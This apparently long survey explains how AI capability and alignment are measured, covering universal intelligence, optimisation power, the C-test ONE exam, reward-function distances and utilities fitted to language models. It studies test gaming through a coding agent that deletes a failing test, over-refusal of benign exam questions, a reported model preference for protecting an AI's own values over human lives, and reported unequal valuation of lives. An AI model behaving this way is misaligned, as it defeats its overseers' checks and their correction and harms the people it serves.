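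The cause is also disputed. In the thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024), nostalgebraist observes that the 2024 speed-up came from OpenAI's models, and that Anthropic's showed nothing like it until late 2025. Each company's trend steepened once, by a factor of about two. The later break might therefore reflect the same change, large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning, reaching Anthropic a year later, rather than AI agents helping to build their successors.

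Anthropic's threshold for AI-accelerated progress uses a doubling of speed as its working figure, which requires a scale for measuring progress. In the version of its policy in force in 2025, Anthropic used effective compute. It estimated that the effective compute of the leading models had grown about 35-fold a year between 2018 and 2024, and it set the threshold at two years of such growth in one year, which is 35 × 35, or roughly 1,000-fold. This doubles the rate at which the logarithm of effective compute rises. Growth of 70-fold a year would double the yearly factor, but the logarithm would rise only 1.2 times as fast.

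If index points rise linearly with the logarithm of effective compute, doubling the rate of progress on the index is the same as doubling the growth rate of log effective compute. Suppose 10 points correspond to a tenfold increase in effective compute, roughly as they do on Epoch's scale. A trend of 14.5 points a year would then mean 28-fold annual growth, and a trend of 29 points a year would mean about 800-fold annual growth, close to the old threshold. Anthropic's points may differ in size from Epoch's, but the ratio of the two speeds would still be 2. That ratio would change if the relation were curved, and it wouldn't hold at all if progress were measured in hours of time horizon.

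Anthropic said in a securities filing on 10 November 2026 that it had met the threshold, which applies to a speed-up that the company either observes or expects. It based that judgement on its overall rate of progress and on what it expects from future models, not on the measured ratio or on what it had observed from current models.

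## Scales defined by theory: universal intelligence, optimisation power and bits of difficulty

Hours and dollars have true zeros, but as measures of capability they depend on people, such as the engineers METR timed or the clients who set the prices. Some researchers instead derive a scale from a mathematical definition of ability or difficulty. Such a scale wouldn't shift when researchers added stronger models to the comparison, and it could extend to tasks that no person can do.

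### Universal intelligence

The best-known definition comes from *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007), which defines intelligence as an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments" and formalises each part of that phrase. The agent chooses actions. After each action, the environment returns an observation and a reward between 0 and 1, and the agent's goal is to collect reward. In one example, the agent guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads, and wins both coins if it is right. With fair coins, always guessing one head wins half the time, and always guessing none wins a quarter.

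An agent π then has the score

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(μ, π)

The sum runs over every environment μ that a computer program can produce. V is the agent's expected total reward in that environment, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. K is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it on a chosen general-purpose computer, called the reference machine. Each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight, so one 10-bit environment counts as much as 1,024 20-bit environments.

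Adding up rewards requires deciding how to weigh early rewards against later ones. Legg and Hutter compare an agent that quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 in every round with one that explores for 80 rounds at 0.2 and then earns 1.0 in every round. The explorer trails by 36 to about 90 after 100 rounds but leads by 936 to about 900 after 1,000. Giving later rewards less weight settles such cases, but someone has to choose the discount rate. Legg and Hutter wanted a single definition of intelligence rather than a different one for each rate, so they built the discounting into the rewards that each environment gives.

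The machine is the only free choice in the formula, so once it is fixed, any two scores have a definite ratio. But this is a ratio of average rewards, and an agent can earn reward without skill. In the coin game, the better strategy earns twice as much reward as the worse one. If a wrong guess earned half the reward of a right one instead of none, the same strategies would average 0.75 and 0.625, a ratio of 1.2.

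The weights come from Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes the attempt to tie intelligence to good decisions in many environments, but rejects Occam's razor as a reason for these weights. I find the objection persuasive because a rule for choosing between explanations of data doesn't show that simple worlds should count for more in a test. Complexity also measures the length of an environment's rules rather than the difficulty of doing well there. For example, Go is hard to play well, although its rules fit on a page.

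Nobody can compute the universal intelligence score exactly, because no program can find the shortest program for every environment. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) notes that a computer can only approach the true value in the limit, which makes a practical test hard to build.

### How the reference machine can reverse the order

A program that is short on one machine may be long on another. The difference is limited, because a translator of fixed length can always make one machine imitate the other. Switching machines therefore changes complexity by at most a constant, which is the same for every environment. That constant can still have a large effect, because a change of 20 bits changes an environment's weight by a factor of about a million.

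Even small changes to the reference machine can reverse the order of two agents. Suppose that only environments X and Y matter, and that on one machine X takes 2 bits to describe and Y takes 4, while on another X takes 4 and Y takes 2.

| | Reward in X | Reward in Y | Score if X is simpler | Score if Y is simpler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.238 | 0.106 |
| Agent B | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.125 | 0.219 |

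Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, prove an extreme case of this. Hutter designed AIXI, a theoretical agent, to maximise expected reward under these weights, so it has the highest possible score by definition. On a different machine, the same agent can score arbitrarily close to the minimum. Any computable way of behaving, however foolish, scores arbitrarily close to the maximum on some machine.

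The proof uses a "dogmatic prior". Suppose a lazy agent that always presses the left button scores 0.3, and a versatile agent scores 0.8. We can then choose a machine with a very short program for an environment that behaves like a mixture of all the others as long as the agent presses left, but gives no further reward once the agent presses right. If this environment has nine-tenths of the total weight, the lazy agent still scores 0.3, but the versatile agent drops to 0.08 because it tries the right button at the start.

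A partial order can't replace the weights here, as it sometimes can for benchmarks. Leike and Hutter prove that such an order ranks no agent above another across all computable environments, because for any agent some environment rewards what that agent does and punishes everything else, so every comparison depends on the weights. One choice of machine even makes all agents with the same fixed lifetime tie, because it gives each environment the same weight as copies of it in which the actions have swapped meanings.

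These are worst cases. Leike and Hutter describe the machines as unlucky or adversarial, and concede that the one on which everybody ties is unnatural. An ordinary programming language would probably not single out an environment that punishes one button for ever. But ruling out the strange machines requires a definition of a natural machine, and nobody has found one. Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), considers requiring that a short program can translate between the chosen machine and a reference machine, but notes that this only moves the choice to the reference machine. So even as a claim about order, "A is more universally intelligent than B" is meaningful only relative to a named machine.

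### Whether real numbers are enough

Legg and Hutter's score is a real number. Alexander (2020), in *The Archimedean trap*, argues that the real numbers may be too limited for comparing agents. Suppose there is an endless series of agents, each significantly more intelligent than the one before, and a further agent significantly more intelligent than all of them. If a significant difference always means a gap of at least one point, scores in the series rise without limit. The further agent would need a score higher than all of these, and no real number is that large.

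Mathematical theories can have this structure. A mathematician can start with ordinary arithmetic and repeatedly add the statement that the theory so far contains no contradiction. Each theory in this series is stronger than the last, and a further theory can prove that all of them together contain no contradiction. Alexander's earlier paper, *Measuring the intelligence of an idealized mechanical knowing agent* (2019), therefore uses ordinals, numbers that continue past infinity, to measure the intelligence of idealised agents that know theorems. For artificial general intelligence, Alexander claims only that such a series is plausible. Ranking agents by the strength of the theories they accept would also leave out speed, planning and the other abilities they need to get things done.

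Alexander's argument depends on the other premise, that significant gaps have a minimum size. Without it, the series could score 1/2, 3/4, 7/8 and so on, and the further agent could score 1, which would put every agent in the right order. Real numbers can always rank AI systems correctly, because all computer programs can be put in a numbered list, and any ranking of such a list fits into the real numbers. The argument therefore allows real-valued rankings, but if such a series exists, it rules out a real-valued scale on which every significant improvement is worth at least some fixed number of points. Universal intelligence couldn't be such a scale over an endless series anyway, because its scores can't exceed 1, so the gaps must eventually shrink. The problem can't arise among the systems that anyone can test, because there are finitely many of them.

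Alexander makes the same argument about the rewards that developers use to train agents. Real-valued rewards cannot express a case in which each of an endless series of surgical errors is significantly worse than the one before, and killing the patient is significantly worse than any of them.

### Optimisation power

Universal intelligence covers every environment at once. Optimisation power, which the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed in 2008, describes a single result. It requires a ranking of the possible outcomes by how much the agent prefers them, and a baseline distribution that states how common each outcome would be without the agent's efforts. Then

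optimisation power = −log₂(share of outcomes at least as good as the one achieved)

Suppose a school has 1,024 possible timetables, all equally common in the baseline. A planner who finds the best one achieves 10 bits, because 1 in 1,024 is 2 to the power of −10. A planner who finds the 32nd best achieves 5 bits. Someone picking timetables at random would need about 1,024 tries on average to match the first planner and about 32 to match the second, so doubling the bits from 5 to 10 multiplies the search by about 32.

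The calculation uses only the order of the outcomes, so nobody has to decide how much better one timetable is than another. But this means that bits don't measure how much the planner gained, since the best timetable may be barely better than the average one. Bits can also come from luck, and only repeated results can distinguish luck from skill. A random pick from the 1,024 timetables scores about 1.4 bits on average, and someone who wins a lottery at odds of 1 in 14 million scores almost 24 bits.

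Bits add across two problems if the outcomes are independent in the baseline and one joint result counts as at least as good as another only when it is at least as good on both problems. A result in the top 1/32 on one problem and the top 1/8 on another is then in the top 1/256 overall, so 5 bits plus 3 bits is 8 bits. If a gain on one problem can make up for a loss on the other, the bits usually don't add. For example, if higher rolls are better, the chance of rolling at least 5 on a die is 1 in 3, or 1.58 bits, so two fives would be worth 3.17 bits if the bits added. But if only the total matters, two fives are worth 2.58 bits, because the chance of rolling 10 or more with two dice is 1 in 6.

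The number of bits depends on the baseline as much as on the agent. If half of the 1,024 timetables put two classes in one room, one could leave them out because no one would consider them. The two planners would then score 9 and 4 bits instead of 10 and 5, so the difference would still be 5 bits but the ratio would rise from 2 to 2.25. Using what competent planners produce as the baseline changes the difference too. If they find the best timetable a quarter of the time and one of the best 32 half of the time, the two results score 2 bits and 1 bit. The order of two results on one problem stays the same under any baseline in which both are possible. With a stated baseline, optimisation power measures how rare a result is on a ratio scale, because it has a true zero and only the base of the logarithm is a convention.

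### An exam with difficulty in bits

Bits can also measure a problem's difficulty before anyone has solved it. In *Artificiality's First Exam*, Hernández-Orallo (2026) uses them in a test called C-test ONE, which measures difficulty by the complexity of a problem's solution. He objects that universal intelligence weights environments by the complexity of their descriptions, so simple, uninteresting ones dominate the score.

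The measure comes from the computer scientist Leonid Levin. One can find a program for a task by trying all programs and giving shorter ones more time. Finding a program this way takes at most about 2^ℓ × τ steps if it is ℓ bits long and runs for τ steps. The logarithm of that number, ℓ + log₂ τ, is the program's Levin complexity. A problem's difficulty is the lowest Levin complexity of any program that solves it. C-test ONE uses the conditional version, in which the program may use everything the question shows.

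C-test ONE uses a language model as the reference machine and hints in plain words as programs. One question cycles through Michelin stars, basic tastes and days of the week, starting with 1 star, sweet, Monday, 2 stars, sour, Tuesday. It shows 13 terms, which include only four of the five basic tastes, and asks for the next five, the first of which is umami. The small open model Qwen3-14B failed without a hint and with the hint "basic tastes", but succeeded with "5 basic tastes". A hint's length in bits is −log₂ of the probability that the model assigns to its words after the terms shown, which is 31.6 bits for this hint. Qwen3-14B then needed 1,184 tokens to reach the answer, which adds 10.2 bits (log₂ 1,184), for a total difficulty of 41.8 bits.

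A weak model such as Qwen3-14B can set questions for stronger ones because it only has to apply the rule given in the hint, while they have to find it. Gemini 3.6 Flash wrote 151 sequences, and the written rule reliably reproduced 107 of them. For 71 of those, none of the rival rules tried was of similar complexity and fitted the terms shown but continued the sequence differently. Qwen3-14B certified 51 of the 71 by continuing them correctly, either with a hint or without one.

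Twelve AI systems answered each question three times, and an answer counted as correct only if all five terms were right. The rank correlation between difficulty and success was −0.79 (95 per cent interval −0.87 to −0.67). On the question about tastes, GPT-5.6 Sol was right every time. The most common mistake among the other systems was to return to sweet after four tastes.

This is good evidence that the bits put questions roughly in order of difficulty, but a rank correlation can't show that equal differences in bits are equal differences in difficulty. The result also gives little support to the theory behind the bits, since the length in characters of one plain description of each sequence had a correlation of −0.70, and the bits for the hint without the running time had −0.78. Hernández-Orallo expects running time to matter more in longer tasks, where a system may reason for billions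 of tokens.

### Does C-test ONE have a ratio scale?

A system's ability on this test is the difficulty at which it succeeds half the time. Unlike ECI scores, it doesn't depend on how other systems did, but it depends on the reference machine. Hernández-Orallo therefore repeated the analysis with two other small models, Qwen3-8B and Phi-4-reasoning, as reference machines. On a ratio scale, changing the machine should change only the unit, so abilities measured with one machine should be proportional to those measured with another, with no offset.

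The abilities measured with different machines were close to proportional. Straight lines fitted to the three pairs of machines had offsets of +7, +1 and −3 bits, all compatible with zero, and forcing the lines through zero barely worsened the fit. Abilities measured with Qwen3-8B were about 1.46 times those measured with Qwen3-14B, because describing the same rule takes more bits with the weaker model. The table gives the abilities of three of the twelve systems, each calculated as the midpoint between the difficulties at which the system's fitted success rate is two-thirds and one-third.

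| | Qwen3-14B | Qwen3-8B | Phi-4-reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 160 bits | 239 bits | 152 bits |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 87 bits | 121 bits | 78 bits |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 77 bits | 125 bits | 98 bits |
| GPT-5.6 Sol ÷ Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol ÷ Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 2.1 | 1.9 | 1.5 |

The claim that GPT-5.6 Sol can find rules about twice as complex as Claude Haiku 4.5 can is therefore roughly true with any of the three reference machines. Few claims that one model is "twice as capable" as another have passed even a test this limited. The last row is less stable, and Haiku and Flash-Lite swap places when the reference machine changes.

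By itself, proportionality also supports only a log-interval scale, not a ratio scale, because it holds for squared bits as well as for bits. If abilities on one machine are 1.46 times those on another, their squares are proportional too, with a factor of 2.13. For difficulty, the way hints combine fixes the exponent. Two hints written one after the other take the bits of the first plus the bits of the second given the first, so they add much as the lengths of rods laid end to end do. There is no comparable way to add abilities. In Levin's theory, two copies of a system that split a search perfectly gain only one bit over a single copy.

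The factor of 1.46 doesn't follow from the theory either. Under the classical theorem, changing the machine changes complexity by at most a constant number of bits, so the ratio should approach 1 as problems get harder. The constant factor is an empirical pattern from three small language models, two of them from the same family, using the same systems' answers each time. It may not hold for other machines or for much harder questions.

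By construction, each additional bit doubles the search effort. On Qwen3-14B's scale, GPT-5.6 Sol has 1.8 times Haiku's ability in bits, but the corresponding search is about 10²² times as long. A steady gain of 10 bits a year would multiply search effort roughly a thousandfold each year. Choosing between search effort and bits is the same as choosing between minutes and doublings for time horizons. Levin's theory relates search effort to bits, but it doesn't establish which of them is the amount of ability.

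The test has only 51 questions, all of them sequences. Just ten are above 190 bits, where GPT-5.6 Sol should mostly fail. It solved two of those ten on most attempts, which is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 3 to 56 per cent. The bits are upper bounds, since there might be a hint with fewer bits that nobody tried. Three questions have a simpler reading than the intended one. One, for example, lists the last digit of each Fibonacci number, but the terms shown are all below 10, so they look like the ordinary Fibonacci numbers. Leaving out all three questions strengthens the correlation to −0.84.

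### Levels tied to the world's population

The C-test measures one kind of difficulty. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) uses 18 scales, each for a different demand, including logical reasoning, knowledge of several fields, and volume of work. A written rubric describes the levels of each demand (0, 1, 2 and so on), and a language model uses the rubrics to rate every question. A system's ability on each scale is calculated from how its success falls as that demand rises, so it doesn't depend on which other systems took the test. If a system has abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales and a task demands 0, 4, 1 and 0, one would expect it to fail because the task demands more than the system's ability on the second scale.

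The profile predicts success on new tasks better than several standard methods. This prediction requires only that the levels on each scale correspond to abilities on that scale. It doesn't require level 4 to be twice level 2, or a level of reasoning to equal a level of knowledge.

Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, try to give the levels a common unit. They define a question's level as

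L = −log_B(p)

where p is the share of the world's population that would answer correctly and B is the base. With a base of 10, level 1 means that one person in ten would succeed, and level 2 means one in a hundred. This is optimisation power with people in place of outcomes. It has a natural zero, where everybody succeeds, and changing the base only multiplies every level by a constant, so it has a ratio scale for a given population. But a different population would change the ratios, and perhaps the order. Suppose that 10 per cent of the world can answer one question and 1 per cent can answer another, but that among graduates the shares are 20 and 10 per cent. The second question's level is twice the first's for the world and 1.4 times the first's for graduates.

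The zero also changed between versions. According to Romero and colleagues, the earlier rule of thumb was log_B(√B/p), which adds half a level to everything. The two questions then have levels of 1.5 and 2.5, a ratio of 1.67 instead of 2. Romero and colleagues also say the rubrics were designed so that doubling a demand halves the log-odds of success. That can't hold across the whole range, because doubling the demand of a task that is already hard would make it easier. Log-odds of 2 (an 88 per cent chance) would fall to 1 (73 per cent), but log-odds of −2 (12 per cent) would rise to −1 (27 per cent).

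Nobody has given these questions to a representative sample of humanity. Romero and colleagues start from real results, such as those of schoolchildren in international tests, and ask language models to estimate how the whole world would do. They checked the method by having models predict a full sample's results from those of a subgroup. On a set of public reasoning tests, the average error was 3 to 4 percentage points. On TIMSS, an international test of mathematics and science, it was 12 to 16 points, and the predictions correlated with the real results at only about 0.5 to 0.7. The subgroups' unadjusted results correlated with them at about 0.83, so the adjustment seems to have made the predictions worse there. Even an error of 3 points is large for hard questions. If one person in a thousand can answer a question and the estimate is 3.1 per cent, the question is placed at level 1.5 instead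 of level 3.

They then compared the rubric levels with the estimated success rates. If the rubrics had a common base of 10, each level would cut the share of people who succeed tenfold on every scale. The fitted bases were about 32 for volume, 17 for attention, 5.1 for knowledge, and 1 for comprehension and for spatial reasoning. Moving up two levels therefore cuts success about a thousandfold for volume, 26-fold for knowledge and hardly at all for comprehension. With a base of 1, the formula for L is meaningless because the levels don't track how many people succeed. These estimates are rough, but they are evidence against comparing or averaging a system's levels across scales without first recalibrating the scales.

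### Capability as a disposition

Voudouris, Thalmann and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring What AI Systems Might Do*, give a philosophical reason for measuring demands separately from success. They argue that a capability is a disposition, like the fragility of a glass. A glass is fragile because it would break easily if something struck it, even if nothing ever does. Measuring its fragility means finding the force at which it breaks. Measuring a system's capability should likewise mean finding how its chance of success changes as a task becomes more demanding.

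Voudouris and colleagues argue that an average score doesn't measure capability. They compare it to dipping eight crude indicators, including a piece of chocolate and somebody's hand, in a cup of tea and reporting a temperature of 62.5 per cent because five of them reacted. They make a related objection to latent ability models that infer difficulty only from which systems fail. The estimates shift when systems join or leave the comparison, even though the remaining systems haven't changed. They would use such models only with a theory of what makes tasks hard.

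They ask evaluators to state which system they are testing, propose what makes the task hard, measure that property before the test, then vary it and record how often the system succeeds. C-test ONE follows most of this programme, but it shows how easily evaluators can lose track of which system they are testing. Claude Fable 5.1 refused many of the questions, perhaps because they looked like attempts to get around its safeguards, and another model answered in its place. About two-fifths of the replies used to estimate Fable 5.1's ability came from that other model.

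A disposition measured in this way has the same scale as the demand. Suppose one system multiplies 8-digit numbers correctly half the time, and another manages only 4-digit numbers. The first can handle twice as many digits, which is a meaningful ratio. But long multiplication takes 64 single-digit products for two 8-digit numbers and 16 for two 4-digit numbers, so by that count the first system can handle four times as much. Similarly, a glass tumbler that survives a fall from twice the height withstands twice the energy, but only 1.4 times the speed. Engineers can work with either measure because they state which quantity they mean, and physical laws convert one into the other. For AI, as Voudouris and colleagues acknowledge, no mature theory yet identifies the properties that make tasks hard, let alone explains how to convert between them.

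When success depends on several demands, a system's breaking point is a boundary rather than a single number. For example, if both the number of digits and the number of steps in a problem matter, the boundary consists of all the combinations at which the system succeeds half the time. A system is more capable than another at that kind of task if its boundary lies wholly beyond the other's. If the boundaries cross, which system is more capable depends on the mix of digits and steps in the problem.

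## Alignment as agreement between preferences

The scales discussed so far measure what AI systems can do, but alignment also depends on what they try to do. One way to measure alignment is to find out how much a person and the system each value every possible outcome, then calculate how closely their values agree. The type of scale that preferences have determines which calculations make sense.

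### What gambles reveal about utility

Choices between guaranteed outcomes only rank those outcomes. In 1947 the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern proved that choices between gambles also show the relative sizes of the gaps between outcomes. Suppose someone prefers tea to coffee and coffee to water. They have a coffee, and can swap it for a gamble that gives them tea with probability p and water otherwise. If they swap when p is above 0.7 and refuse when it is below, coffee lies 70 per cent of the way from water to tea, or at 70 on a scale with water at 0 and tea at 100.

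The proof requires a person's choices to meet four conditions:

- They can compare any two gambles.
- Their preferences never run in a circle.
- If they prefer A to B and B to C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good to them as B. (This condition is called continuity.)
- If they prefer A to B, they also prefer any gamble that includes A to the same gamble with B in its place.

Anyone who meets these conditions chooses as if they were maximising the average value of some utility function over the possible results. Only the zero and unit of that function are arbitrary, so utility is measured on an interval scale.

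The step from water to coffee is therefore 2.3 times the step from coffee to tea (70 to 30) in any units. This ratio describes the risks the person would accept, not how much they enjoy each drink. Ratios of the utilities themselves are meaningless, as on any interval scale, and utilities can't be added across people. If Ann prefers plan 1 by 10 points and Ben prefers plan 2 by 8, plan 1 has the higher total. Doubling all of Ben's numbers reverses that result, although Ben would still make the same choices.

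### Three measures of agreement

A measure of agreement between two utility functions is meaningful only if it stays the same when the zero or unit of either function changes. Suppose a person asks a coding agent to fix a faulty program. The table gives invented utilities for the person and for two possible agents.

| | Person | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixes the fault | 10 | 8 | 10 |
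| Asks for help | 8 | 10 | 1 |
| Leaves the program alone | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Deletes the test that exposes the fault | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| **Correlation with the person** | | 0.93 | −0.08 |
| **Share of value lost** | | 20% | 0% |
| **Raw distance** | | 2.8 | 11.6 |

Raw distance is the square root of the summed squared differences between the two sets of utilities, and it fails the test. If we multiply System A's utilities by ten, its preferences stay the same but its distance from the person rises from 2.8 to 121. A system with preferences exactly opposite to the person's (utilities of 0, 2, 6 and 10) would be only 15.5 away.

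Correlation passes this test because it doesn't depend on the zero or unit of either utility function. It equals 1 only when the two functions differ in nothing but their zero and unit, so the system and the person would make the same choice between any two gambles.

The share of value lost also passes. Regret is how much less utility the person gets from the system's top choice than from their own. This measure divides regret by the difference in utility between the person's best and worst options. System A would ask for help, which loses the person 2 of the 10 points between those options. The measure requires an interval scale for the person's preferences but only a ranking for the system's.

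Correlation and value lost rank the two systems differently. System B loses no value because it shares the person's favourite, but if it can't fix the fault, it will delete the test, the person's worst option. System A would still ask for help, which is then the best option left. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, make the same point about a system that learns its user's first choice but swaps the second and third. It behaves perfectly until the first choice becomes unavailable. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) accordingly classes measures that compare only the best choices as weak, and those that compare the whole set of values as strong.

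Both measures also depend on which outcomes the evaluator includes. Adding an option to wipe the disk, worth −90 to the person, cuts System A's loss from 20 to 2 per cent without changing its behaviour. Correlation also depends on how much weight each outcome gets. The figures in the table weight all four equally. If fixing the fault and asking for help each get 49 per cent of the weight and the other two outcomes each get 1 per cent, System A's correlation drops from 0.93 to 0.03. If fixing the fault and leaving the program alone each get 49 per cent instead, System B's correlation rises to 0.94, although it still ranks deleting the test above asking for help. A correlation between preferences therefore means little unless the evaluator states the weights and the reason for them.

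### Distances between reward functions

In reinforcement learning, a reward function R(s, a, s′) gives the reward for taking action a in state s and arriving in state s′. Developers often learn this function from a person's judgements, so they want to know how far the learned function is from the one that person has in mind.

Reward functions can differ in one further way without any difference in what they encourage. A developer might give a robot a point for each step towards a door and take one away for each step back. Walking in circles then earns nothing, so the bonus speeds up learning without changing which behaviour is best. This is potential shaping, which in general has the form

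R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where Φ gives each state any number the developer likes and γ, the discount rate, sets how much later rewards count.

The distance that Gleave and colleagues proposed, called EPIC, first removes shaping by replacing R with

C(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

where E is an average over randomly drawn states S and S′ and actions A. If someone raises Φ(s) by 5, the reward for leaving s falls by 5, but so does the average reward for leaving s, which the formula subtracts, so the two changes cancel. The second step is to calculate the correlation ρ between the two resulting functions over a chosen distribution of transitions, and convert it to a distance of √((1 − ρ)/2). Equivalent rewards are at distance 0 and opposite ones at 1. Unrelated rewards are at about 0.71, so a distance of 0.7 doesn't mean "70 per cent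 misaligned".

Gleave and colleagues proved that the regret from following the best policy for the wrong reward is at most

16 × K × ‖R‖ × D / (1 − γ)

Here D is the EPIC distance, ‖R‖ is the typical size of the true rewards, and K measures how well the chosen distribution covers the situations that the best policies (rules for choosing actions) lead to. If each step earns +1 or −1 and γ is 0.99, total reward lies between −100 and 100. With D at 0.01 and K at 1, the loss is at most 16, or 8 per cent of that range. Once K exceeds 12.5, the bound is wider than the whole range, so it guarantees nothing. For a grid of 100 squares with four possible moves, even uniform coverage guarantees only that K is at most 40,000.

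Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) object in *STARC* that this bound compares the loss with the size of the rewards, not with the range of total reward that a system's behaviour can produce. If a system receives most of the reward whatever it does, a loss that is small relative to the rewards may be everything it could have gained. EPIC can also put a positive distance between reward functions that rank all policies identically. For example, two reward functions may differ only in that one always gives 1 for an action and the other gives 0 or 2 on a coin toss, which is the same on average. The STARC distances remove this difference as well as shaping, then divide each reward function by its overall size and measure how far apart the results are.

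For any STARC distance d there are constants L and U, which don't depend on the two rewards, such that:

- if the system's reward ranks a new policy at least as high as an old one, switching to the new one costs the person at most U × d of the attainable range;
- some such switch costs at least L × d of that range.

If U × d is 0.05, no change the system would count as an improvement will make the person worse off by more than 5 per cent of what is attainable. This is more useful than a correlation alone because it limits how much the person can lose. But the limit holds only for the environment in question, and the proof assumes finitely many states and actions.

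A STARC distance has a true zero, at which the two rewards rank every policy in the same order. Its ratios are only approximate, because any two distances with both guarantees can differ by constant factors. If one distance always lies between half and twice another, the two can disagree on which of two systems is closer unless one system is more than four times as far away as the other. Squaring a distance would break the guarantees, so the exponent can't be chosen arbitrarily. For example, correlations of 0.96 and 0.99 fall short of 1 by 0.04 and 0.01, a ratio of 4, but the corresponding distances are 0.14 and 0.07, a ratio of 2. The guarantees apply to the second ratio, so defining "misalignment" as one minus the correlation would exaggerate the difference in worst-case loss.

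In tests on small random environments, the STARC distance had a correlation of 0.86 with regret, compared with 0.78 for EPIC. In a simulated robot arm, Skalse and colleagues had to estimate the distance from samples. They estimated the distance from the true reward to a shaped copy of it as 0.90, when it should have been 0. The estimates were 1.38 for a random reward and 1.71 for the opposite reward. The order was right, but sampling noise had removed the scale's true zero, so the estimates don't support claims about ratios.

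### Later reward distances

Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos (2025), in *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity*, address another sampling problem. A 10-by-10 grid has at least 10,000 conceivable transitions, but an agent that can only step to a neighbouring square will see fewer than 400 of them. The missing transitions distort the averages that EPIC uses to remove shaping. Their distance, SRRD, adds terms to correct for this. They also criticise STARC because its calculations can take about as much computation as training a policy, which reward distances were meant to avoid.

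All these distances require knowing the true reward, which is rarely possible outside a benchmark. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues, 2025) instead compares a person's ranking of example behaviours with the ranking implied by the reward function. When there are no ties, its Trajectory Alignment Coefficient is the number of pairs ranked the same way minus the number ranked the opposite way, divided by the total number of pairs. In the table above, System A's ranking matches the person's on five pairs out of six and scores 0.67, while System B's matches on three and scores 0. Because the coefficient uses only order, it counts every swapped pair equally. A system that swapped the person's two worst options, which are 4 points apart, would also score 0.67. In a study, 11 practitioners picked reward functions that worked well 41 per cent more often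 when they had access to the coefficient. *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026) extends the coefficient's use from tuning rewards to learning them.

A reward can be far from the reference reward and still produce good behaviour. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) examined rewards that automated methods had designed for two sets of simulated control tasks. The rank correlation between a reward's EPIC distance from the reference and its benchmark score was −0.08 on one set and +0.08 on the other. This is consistent with the theory, because EPIC's bound only limits the harm when the distance is small, and a robot can learn the same task from many different rewards. Ranking systems by such distances can therefore be uninformative when none of them is close to the target.

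### Utilities fitted to a language model's choices

Finished language models have no reward function that an outsider can read off, so researchers infer their preferences from choices. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked 23 models to choose between pairs drawn from 500 outcomes, such as receiving a kayak or a 10 per cent fall in global poverty. They asked about each pair repeatedly and in both orders, then fitted the formula

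P(x over y) = N((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

where μ is an outcome's average utility, σ is how much that utility varies, and N is the cumulative normal curve. If the gap in utility equals the combined spread, the model picks the better outcome 84 per cent of the time. The intervals come from the curve, as they do on latent ability scales.

Unlike most capability scales, this one has had its intervals independently tested. Mazeika and colleagues also offered the models gambles, such as a 50 per cent chance of $100, and compared each gamble's fitted utility with the average utility of its possible results. The mismatch was smaller in larger models, so in those models the intervals inferred from inconsistent choices are roughly those that von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory requires.

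The best-known result is that GPT-4o would trade roughly 10 American lives for one Japanese life. Mazeika and colleagues calculated this exchange rate by fitting a curve, U(N) = a ln N + b, to the utility of N units of each good, and then finding what amounts of two goods had equal utility.

Finding two amounts of equal value requires only an ordinal scale, since equal utilities stay equal under any order-preserving change. But a single exchange rate applies to all amounts only if the two curves have the same slope a. Suppose the utility of saving N people is ln N for one country and 0.5 ln N + 2.3 for another. One life in the second country is then worth 10 in the first, but 100 lives in the second are worth only 100 in the first. A rate of 10 to 1 also doesn't mean that one life has ten times the utility of another, because utility on a logarithmic curve isn't proportional to the number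 of lives.

### Preferences that change with the task

Mazeika and colleagues found that the fitted utilities changed little when they translated the questions, added typing errors or relabelled the options. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) tested a larger change by having five models make the choices while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, or with no task. The order of 50 outcomes stayed broadly the same, with an average rank correlation of 0.96 between contexts, but about 61 per cent of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two contexts. For the median pair of outcomes, the highest exchange rate was 2.47 times the lowest.

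That last figure depends on stronger assumptions about the scale than Mazeika's rates do. Trhlik and colleagues divided one utility by another, measuring both from an arbitrary zero, an outcome called "no change". Such a ratio is unstable when either utility is near zero, which may explain some of the most extreme shifts they found. Changes in how models ranked outcomes are better evidence. For six of seven world regions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing changes to an AI's own values above preventing a death there when it was writing a school essay, but it did so for none of the regions when it had no task.

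In other tests, too, preferences depended on how the question was asked. In *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts* (2026), models defended self-direction when a prompt framed it negatively but gave it lower priority under pressure. *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?* (2026) found that expanding moral dilemmas from two options to four changed the values expressed in both people's and models' choices. So the human preferences that models are compared with may be unstable too.

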